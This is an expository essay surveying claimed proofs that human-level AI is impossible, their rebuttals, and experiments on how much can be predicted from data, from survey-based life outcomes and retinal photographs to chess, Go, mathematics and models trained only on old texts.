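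Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every efficient learner fails on some distribution, but their conclusion requires a proof that they all fail on one particular distribution, that of human behavior. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT, which is easy.

Human behavior is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images they see have the regular structure of natural scenes. A learner can use such facts to rule out a great many distributions in advance.

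Guerzhoy also argues that the proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. No step in it uses a fact about people, so one could replace human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The argument would then show that no practical method can learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner needs only one threshold for this, and a few hundred examples are enough to place it well.

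Ordinary conversation also contradicts the broad reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Suppose a behavior is a reply of 20 characters, using only letters and spaces. There are more than $10^{28}$ such replies, so even if a billion of them suit a given question, a random reply has less than a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of being suitable. A chatbot that gives a suitable reply to half of everyday questions beats chance by nearly 50 percentage points. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so a defender could object that everyday questions are too short for it to apply. But then the theorem makes no prediction for situations of any particular length, including the ones people face.

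The size limit matters too. If the learner may write a longer program, Gaussian elimination quickly learns the parities in Hirahara's construction. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the engineer to buy more memory, and argue that the same difficulty then arises with a new, larger $K$. But it arises for a different distribution, and the extra memory may have solved the problem for the original one.

They also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Those concessions make the task easier, but as Guerzhoy points out, requiring the method to handle every distribution makes the task harder. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from human data.

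*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes to the other extreme and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions. Ciphers are a counterexample, since no AI system will read messages encrypted with a secure cipher in a reasonable time without the key. People choose cipher keys at random, so the keys used in practice follow the distribution that the security theorem assumes. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show a similar match between their theorem and human behavior.

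### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-level AI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Someone could conceivably repair the proof by reducing a hard problem to learning from genuine human data, but Guerzhoy describes three barriers to doing so.

The repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, because a reduction has to turn each case of the hard problem into a case of learning from people. One could argue that human behavior is "almost" arbitrary, but this would need its own proof. Known examples of unlearnable distributions include the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behavior naturally contains anything like this.

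Another approach is to look for an unlearnable part within human behavior. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but the intermediate steps may then become part of the data and make learning easier. The algorithms people follow may also already exist as computer code, which could be in the learner's training data.

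A defender could still construct a hard case by withholding crucial data from the learner. If a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad and the learner never sees the pad, no learner can predict the encrypted messages. But another person without the pad couldn't either, so failing at this task doesn't put a machine below human level. Guerzhoy requires that the unlearnable part be interesting in its own right.

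The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others, which every learner needs because of the no free lunch theorems. Networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their bias suits photographs. Some learner might have a bias that suits human behavior equally well, even if a search without such a bias would take impractically long. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find the right bias, but nobody has proved that we can't.

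Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the original paper's claim the same year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even with astronomical resources.

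That statement is stronger than the theorem would support even if the proof were sound. An intractable problem is solvable with enough resources, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe human-level AI as possible in principle. Much of their advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. For example, Guest points out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, so a model that predicts what people do may not explain why they do it.

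### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* bases its argument on the mathematics of complex systems. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
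4. No mathematical model can predict how a complex system behaves.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to predict because their behavior depends on their history, not just on the last step or two, and because averages over time and space lose essential information about them. They say even an approximate model fails, because its errors grow exponentially. This is a real obstacle in some fields, such as weather forecasting, where small measurement errors grow until a forecast for several weeks ahead is useless.

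But a weather model can keep producing realistic storms long after its output has stopped matching the actual weather. Similarly, an AI system could behave like *a* person without predicting what any particular person will do next. Identical twins soon diverge too, without either falling below human level. Rapaport makes the related point that human intelligence covers a range, and a system only has to get within it.

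Rapaport also rejects the third step. An emulation reproduces in detail how something works, while a simulation only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers aim for simulation. Landgrebe and Smith write that they would need to know which cells and molecules produce a given memory, but an engineer doesn't need to know this to build a machine that remembers things. Building something also doesn't require a complete mathematical analysis of it. People have built working steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith list among the systems that mathematics cannot fully analyze.

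The fourth step claims a mathematical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith compare it to the proof that no program solves the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. At most, they show that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough. They argue that new mathematics could not do so either, because it would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having thought it impossible. That is an appeal to authority, and the authorities don't all agree. Rapaport quotes a textbook, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, that describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

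The demand for accurate prediction would also rule out people. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine must cope with an environment full of complex systems, and that inexact predictions aren't good enough for this. Human drivers face the same environment with incomplete knowledge, and they sometimes crash. Rapaport argues that a useful model must leave things out, because an agent that attended to every detail could never act.

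They argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. In 2023 Rapaport replied that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he treated whether it understands language as a separate question.

### The infinite choice barrier

In 2025 Max Schlereth published a shorter argument, the "infinite choice barrier". It concerns a program that must choose an answer to every problem in an infinite space. The program's loss on a problem measures how far its answer is from the best one. Schlereth's theorem is that for any positive number $\varepsilon$, the loss is at least $\varepsilon$ on some problem. He concludes that a machine with general intelligence is impossible.

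As stated, the theorem is false for many measures of loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, no problem can produce a loss of 2. The proof also has a more basic error. It uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program is nearly optimal, then concludes that no program is nearly optimal. This doesn't follow. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it prints the number 3, but many programs do print 3.

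Even a corrected proof would only show that every program does badly on some problem. This is also true of people. Schlereth accepts that human decisions about such problems may be wrong, so a fair comparison would allow the machine to be wrong as well.

Schlereth adds that a program works with a fixed set of symbols and so can't invent new concepts. On this view, a machine that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But Einstein explained relativity using existing letters and mathematical signs. A finite alphabet allows infinitely many texts, including descriptions of concepts nobody had when the alphabet came into use.

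The idea that machines can't originate anything is much older. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) classes this as a claim that some human abilities are uncomputable. Read literally, her statement is true, because a program's results follow from its instructions and input. But the person who writes the instructions may not know what the results will be, as with a program that searches for a proof of an open conjecture.

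Schlereth's final argument concerns quantities with such extreme outliers that their average is infinite. The average of a sample never settles on a value, no matter how large the sample gets, and Schlereth infers that learning fails. But a learner can still estimate the median, or the chance of exceeding a given value. When the data don't allow a reliable prediction, people can't make one either.

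### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a working example, or existence proof, of a physical object with human-level intelligence. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. To conclude that a computer can have human-level intelligence, we must also assume that brains do nothing uncomputable. That is, given enough time and memory, a program could calculate what a brain does, or the probabilities of what it might do, as accurately as necessary.

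Most scientists who study the question accept this premise, largely because the known physics of cells and molecules appears to be computable. Even a quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time. But nobody has proved the premise, and some authors deny it:

- Penrose holds that the brain depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, and which physicists have yet to discover.
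- Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain and mind are not machines "of any kind".
- Against Professional Philosophy's essay argues against the computational theory of mind, partly on the basis of Gödel's theorem.

Others take positions in between. Rapaport writes that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the brain computes, but in a broader sense than Turing's. John Searle accepted that the brain is a machine but denied that running a program is enough for understanding. His objection leaves open whether a program could *do* everything a person can do.

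Even if the human brain is uncomputable, that alone can't rule out a machine that matches human behavior of limited length. An hour of typed conversation in which the two sides write at most 10,000 characters in total can go only finitely many ways. A table could in principle list, for every possible beginning, a reply that an intelligent person might give. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would converse as well as the people who wrote them. But the table would need more than $10^{14{,}000}$ entries, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The brain is much better evidence that human-level AI is possible, because it shows that a small and efficient device can converse at that level.

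Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computation, and their Ingenia Theorem covers any learning method. A growing child is then a computational process that acquires human-level behavior in less than twenty years. Evolution gives the child a great deal of help, but the human genome contains less than 800 megabytes of data. The child's learning contradicts the idea that human behavior is too hard for *any* physical learner, unless the child's brain uses a process that no computer can carry out efficiently. It is consistent with the theorem itself, because a child couldn't learn every distribution either.

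A defender could reply that evolution did the difficult part. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then, because physical processes on Earth produced some, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. But neither has to be true, because intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. Evolution had to solve only one problem of a fixed size, with billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms to do it. That problem may also have been much easier than the worst case.

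A working example shows that something is possible in principle, but not that a particular method will achieve it. Birds show that objects heavier than air can fly, yet many inventors who copied their flapping wings never left the ground. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they are right on this point. The brain's existence doesn't show that a transformer trained on text can reach human level, or that the necessary computing power will be affordable. It also doesn't show that machines can surpass people, since a brain is an example only of what people can already do.

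## Experiments on how much can be learned from given data

A learner's success at a task shows that its data contained enough information. Its failure could mean that the information is missing, so no learner could do better with the same data, or that the learner didn't extract it. We can prove that the information is missing for a fair coin, but nobody knows the distribution of most real data well enough to calculate a limit, so researchers have looked for one by experiment.

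### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000. A 2017 contest used its data. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, psychological tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

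Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report the results as $R^2$, which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an $R^2$ of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

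The teams used very different methods, but even the two most dissimilar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Combining the predictions did not make them substantially more accurate. These results could mean that the teams had extracted everything the data contained, or that they had all missed the same pattern.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes. They split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(X)$ into two parts:

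$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The first part, the irreducible error, comes from differences in outcome between families with identical values on every variable, and plays the same role as the Bayes error. The second, the learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for such families. To measure the two separately, researchers would need many families with identical values. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, so no two families are likely to match.

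Lundberg and colleagues instead interviewed 40 of the families, favoring those whose children had grades far from the best algorithm's predictions. Some of the surprises came from events after age 9. One girl's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Other causes were present before age 9, but the survey missed them. An elderly neighbor got one girl ready for school every morning, and her grades were much better than predicted. Another girl had physical fights with her mother, but the lowest of the survey's four options for describing their relationship was "not very close", which she chose.

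No learner can predict the events after age 9 from data that stop at age 9, though a better survey could have recorded the neighbor and the fights. The interviews don't measure how much of the total error each cause explains, and a family can usually find some explanation for a child's grades in hindsight. The lead interviewers did not know the children's actual or predicted grades, which reduces the risk of such explanations.

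The effect of more data also depends on whether it adds families or variables. Adding families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Adding variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because there would be more combinations to learn about.

In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, with up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected method did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). Sex and height percentile at age 9 alone predicted height as well as the full procedure did.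 Across all outcomes, the median gain in $R^2$ over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

All these models came from standard software. Cantrell and colleagues did not try newer methods, such as networks pretrained on many other tables of data, and call their performance an open question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that the original contest supports the claim that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, but not the broader claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

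### A ceiling for predicting births

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The contest also tried to calculate the highest score possible with the data. One part used a small survey, and the other used government registers that cover the whole population. The score, F1, combines the share of actual births that a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect model scores 1.

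| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,382 | About 6 million |
| Actual births that the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Its predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample than in the registers, which makes a high F1 score easier to get. The best survey model scored 0.63 with the same share of births as in the registers. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each type on the same people, the register model's predictions still had larger errors than the survey model's.

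Survey respondents said whether and when they intended to have children, and a model that used only this answer scored 0.64. The registers don't record these intentions, and other survey questions could not replace the answer. Adding more people to the register data would hardly help, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

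To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depend only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determines the month in which a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth, and whether contraception fails. They fitted a model that used each simulated person's age, partnership and intentions, so its remaining errors came from chance alone. The ceiling is lower if contraceptive failures cause 17% of births than if they cause 1%, and this difference accounts for most of the range.

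The simulation is better evidence than a group of models with similar scores, because it is based on knowledge of how births happen. But the ceiling still depends on what counts as chance. A medical test of fertility would make some of what the simulation treats as chance predictable, which would raise the ceiling. The simulation also leaves out unexpected separations, and including them would lower the ceiling.

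*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that researchers can never know whether they have reached the limit of how well an outcome can be predicted, because they cannot foresee what information people will collect or how good algorithms will become. It recommends calling outcomes hard to predict "with current data and technology". This is good advice for surveys, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a proof can establish the limit when the process that generates the data is known, as with a one-time pad.

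### Reading a person's sex from the retina

Doctors had examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s but knew of no visible difference that would let them tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it identified which was which 97% of the time. Its estimates of patients' ages were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

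By the data-processing inequality, the network can't have added information about the patients to their photographs, so it must have extracted information already in the photographs that the doctors had missed.

The network may have relied on something other than the eye, such as differences between clinics. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) tested a similar model on photographs taken at another hospital with a different camera. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, but most of the drop came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was 85.4% on eyes where the center of the retina was healthy. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks trained on diseased eyes can also predict sex.

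Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then used a network to find features that people could learn to see. According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, they derived 14 hypotheses from the network's behavior and verified five. Men's retinas, for example, have more visible blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. Both groups' scores rose from 50%, no better than chance, to about 66% after the training.

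The network predicted sex from the photographs even though the agreement among ophthalmologists before 2017 would have looked like strong evidence that they contained no information about it. The agreement among the Fragile Families teams is therefore weak evidence that their data lacked the information needed for better predictions. Missing information is still more likely for the families than for the photographs, because the survey data stop six years before the outcome, while a photograph shows the eye as it is now. But the network had more than a hundred times as many training cases as the teams did, so some of the teams' error was probably learning error.

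In the same study of retinas, the network estimated body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, with an average error of 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average. Nobody yet knows whether the photographs contain little information about weight or a better network could find more.

### The entropy of English

For text, the ceiling depends on the entropy of the next letter given the letters before it. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated this entropy with a guessing game. A person read part of a text and guessed the next letter until she got it right. Fewer guesses indicate less uncertainty, so Shannon could use the numbers of guesses to calculate bounds on the entropy. With 100 letters of preceding text, he put it between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, it would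 be 4.75 bits.

Shannon thought the entropy of English was close to leveling off at around 100 letters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeats his guessing game with language models in place of people and finds structure over longer distances. Some of the uncertainty that had looked unavoidable could therefore be reduced by using information in earlier text that Shannon's readers didn't have or didn't use.

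Later estimates are similar in size but measure slightly different things. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. The loss gives an upper bound on the entropy because it includes a penalty for the model's mistakes. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counts which characters follow recurring sequences instead of using a language model. It estimates 0.77 bits per character for human prose from older books and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5.

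Another estimate comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both grow, the two fractions shrink toward zero and the loss approaches the constant $E$. Hoffmann and colleagues found $E = 1.69$ nats per token and interpreted it as the entropy of the text.

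They chose $E$ and the other constants to fit the losses of models they had already trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of the original charts, and found $E = 1.82$. The two fits predict similar losses for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, 1.94 from the first and 1.97 from the second. But the first implies that further scaling could remove 0.25 nats of that loss, and the second only 0.16.

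The constant $E$ in a scaling law describes the loss that one type of learner approaches. Even a perfect measurement of $E$ would not prove a floor, because a different type of learner could reach a lower loss. Suppose researchers train a series of models to predict the digits of π, and none of them finds a pattern in them. Every model's loss will level off near 3.32 bits per digit, the entropy of a random digit, so the fitted $E$ will be about 3.32. The true floor is zero, because a short program can print the digits.

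Jiang and colleagues, whose work Zhao describes, make this distinction exact. They divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and a remainder that looks random to it. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short key into a long string, falls almost entirely into the remainder, although the key determines every bit. They also find that the order in which the same data is presented can change how much of the structure is learnable. When a model's loss stops falling, we can't tell from the loss curve how much of the apparent noise a better learner could predict.

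### Whether human data cap a system at human level

People often argue that a system trained on human output can't exceed human ability. Training rewards the model for predicting what a person would write or do next, so, they reason, a perfectly trained model would behave like a person and perform no better.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used chess to test directly whether a model can outperform the people whose data it learns from. They trained transformers on lists of moves from online games, using only games by players below a certain rating and giving no instruction in strategy. When the models almost always chose the move to which they gave the highest probability, those trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them.

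The effect is similar to a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player has a 40% chance of finding the best move and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, none with a probability above 10%. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40%. It plays like one of them if it picks moves at random according to its probabilities, but it plays the best move every time if it always picks the most likely one.

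This works only if the players make different mistakes, because the model repeats mistakes that most of them make. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games. The experiment refutes the claim that a model can't surpass the best player in its training data, but it doesn't show that imitation alone can take a model far beyond that player.

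Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply two numbers, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest of the line. Likewise, a scientist can run an experiment before writing down the result, while a model has to predict the result from a description of the experiment. Training therefore rewards some abilities that the writers never needed, though the model may not acquire them.

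A system can also learn from data that humans did not produce. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. That version had learned partly from human games.

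The same paper compares imitation with self-play. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on human experts' moves. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after training for a day. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the learner gets feedback that doesn't depend on how well people play.

Mathematics offers similar feedback, because a program can check a proof whether or not a person could have found it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the exponent of $n$ in the maximum number of pairs approaches 1 as $n$ grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, so for some fixed $\delta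 > 0$ there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The training data can't have included the disproof, because nobody had found one before.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved at the start of November 2026. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. The first version was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and other researchers soon produced one of about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat notes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. This makes it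 harder to say how much of the proof is due to the model alone, but no human text contained the proof.

These cases refute the general claim that a system trained on human data cannot exceed human level. But a model that reproduces typical human output, with no selection among its answers and no outside feedback, will still perform at about the level of that output.

### A falling apple

An older dispute concerns how much an ideal reasoner could infer about the world from very little data. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilization of very intelligent people receives images from another universe, years apart. They use the time between images to work out that universe's physics. They discover that they are a simulation running on a computer there, and eventually outwit the slow-thinking beings who built it.

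Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be considering the theory, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The blogger titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a superintelligence could not, because simpler explanations fit the frames and nothing in them favors relativity over Newton's theory. The sizes of the effects support this. Suppose the apple falls one meter and each pixel covers a millimeter. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's center, but this shifts the apple by less than a tenth of a micrometer. The extra shift from relativity is smaller than a proton. Three frames can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because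 a parabola fits any three positions at equal time intervals.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one in titotal's title, since he says only that general relativity would be under consideration. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is already considering it before the first frame, because it starts with every computable hypothesis, but then the apple has contributed nothing. A frame may contain millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity, but how much it can teach about gravity depends on the mutual information between the frame and the law of gravity. At this resolution, the apple's motion provides almost no information for choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

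A long video of the night sky through a good telescope would help more, because it would show that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Intelligence can reduce the amount of data a learner needs, but even a very intelligent learner can't use data to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same observations.

### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more realistic test, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

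The evidence available in 1911 was far richer than three frames of an apple. Astronomers had measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, experiments had shown to high precision that different materials fall at the same rate, Einstein had published special relativity, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein's success suggests that the necessary information was available, though he also had four more years of work and discussion with colleagues.

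In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value that his finished theory gives. A model trained on the literature of 1911 would give that figure if it only repeated its sources. If it gave the later value instead, it would have derived it, unless the answer had leaked into its training data.

Leaks of later text into the training data are a serious problem, since a scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a library catalog may give a later book too early a date. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have been too small, or too little old text might survive in digital form to train a strong reasoner, even though that text contains the evidence for relativity.

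Researchers have built models of this type, though much smaller than the leading ones. The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The training text for the earliest version stops at 1913. The project's main purpose is to let historians explore the views of a period without the influence of later events.

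In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe training a larger model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether it could write programs in Python, which appeared in 1991, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. It solved only very simple problems, mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting letters and correctly wrote the decoding function. The model did much worse than a comparable one trained on modern web text, but it had applied what it knew to something outside its training data.

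An earlier version also had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, so the filtering had let some later text through. Neither project reports a derivation of general relativity, but their models are too weak for this to be much evidence of what the texts of the period contain.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The human results showed that the games give enough information to solve them, at least for players with ordinary human experience, so the models' low scores had to come from the models or from how the test connected them to the games.

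In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, so nearly 30 points depended on the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, so most of the improvement since March did not require an adapted one.

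## Why proofs of impossibility are hard to obtain

For much of two thousand years, mathematicians were sure that nobody could divide every angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. They had no proof and no idea what one would look like, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), which draws on a book by David Richeson. Pierre Wantzel published a proof in 1837.

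Wantzel's proof depends on turning the task into algebra. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees would produce a length $x$ that satisfies $8x^3 - 6x - 1 = 0$, and no combination of those operations solves this equation. For many AI capabilities, nobody has a mathematical description from which a proof could start.

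### Defining the target

A theorem about writing a great novel would need a mathematical definition of a great novel. Suppose the definition is "a text that the Booker Prize judges would choose". For any such text, even one nobody has written yet, there is a program that prints it, so no theorem can show that programs can't produce a particular book. An impossibility theorem has to concern an unlimited family of tasks, or a learner that lacks some information.

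One could instead ask for a program that pleases every possible reader. This is impossible for any program that doesn't know who is reading, and for human novelists too, because some possible reader would dislike whatever they write.

The task "run a company" has the same difficulty. Nobody can make a profit in every possible market, because some have no buyers. Choosing the most profitable mix of products, given fixed prices and a fixed stock of materials, is a precise task, but it leaves out most of what managers do, and ordinary software has done it for decades.

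The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues was too broad because its definition of human behavior included any data that an efficient program can generate. Guerzhoy considers narrower versions, but they may cover too little to have interesting implications for human intelligence.

Even in mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) notes that if someone mistranslates a theorem into the language of the proof checker Lean, Lean may verify a different theorem. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, also says his mother asked whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it works, but Lean would first need a definition of a working answering machine.

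### Ruling out every algorithm

Even when a problem is precisely defined, such as solving 3-SAT or finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other, a proof that no efficient algorithm exists must cover algorithms that nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no setting of a neural network's weights solves such a problem, and that every other efficient algorithm fails too.

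The obvious argument, that there are too many candidate solutions to try, fails because Gaussian elimination quickly finds the right parity among $2^{100}$ candidates. A valid proof that 3-SAT is hard has to use some feature of 3-SAT that the parity problem lacks. Experts see many failed attempts at such a proof, and some get into print. Aaronson describes the paper "SAT requires exhaustive search" as nonsense, and reports that the journal's editor-in-chief declined to retract it after complexity theorists objected.

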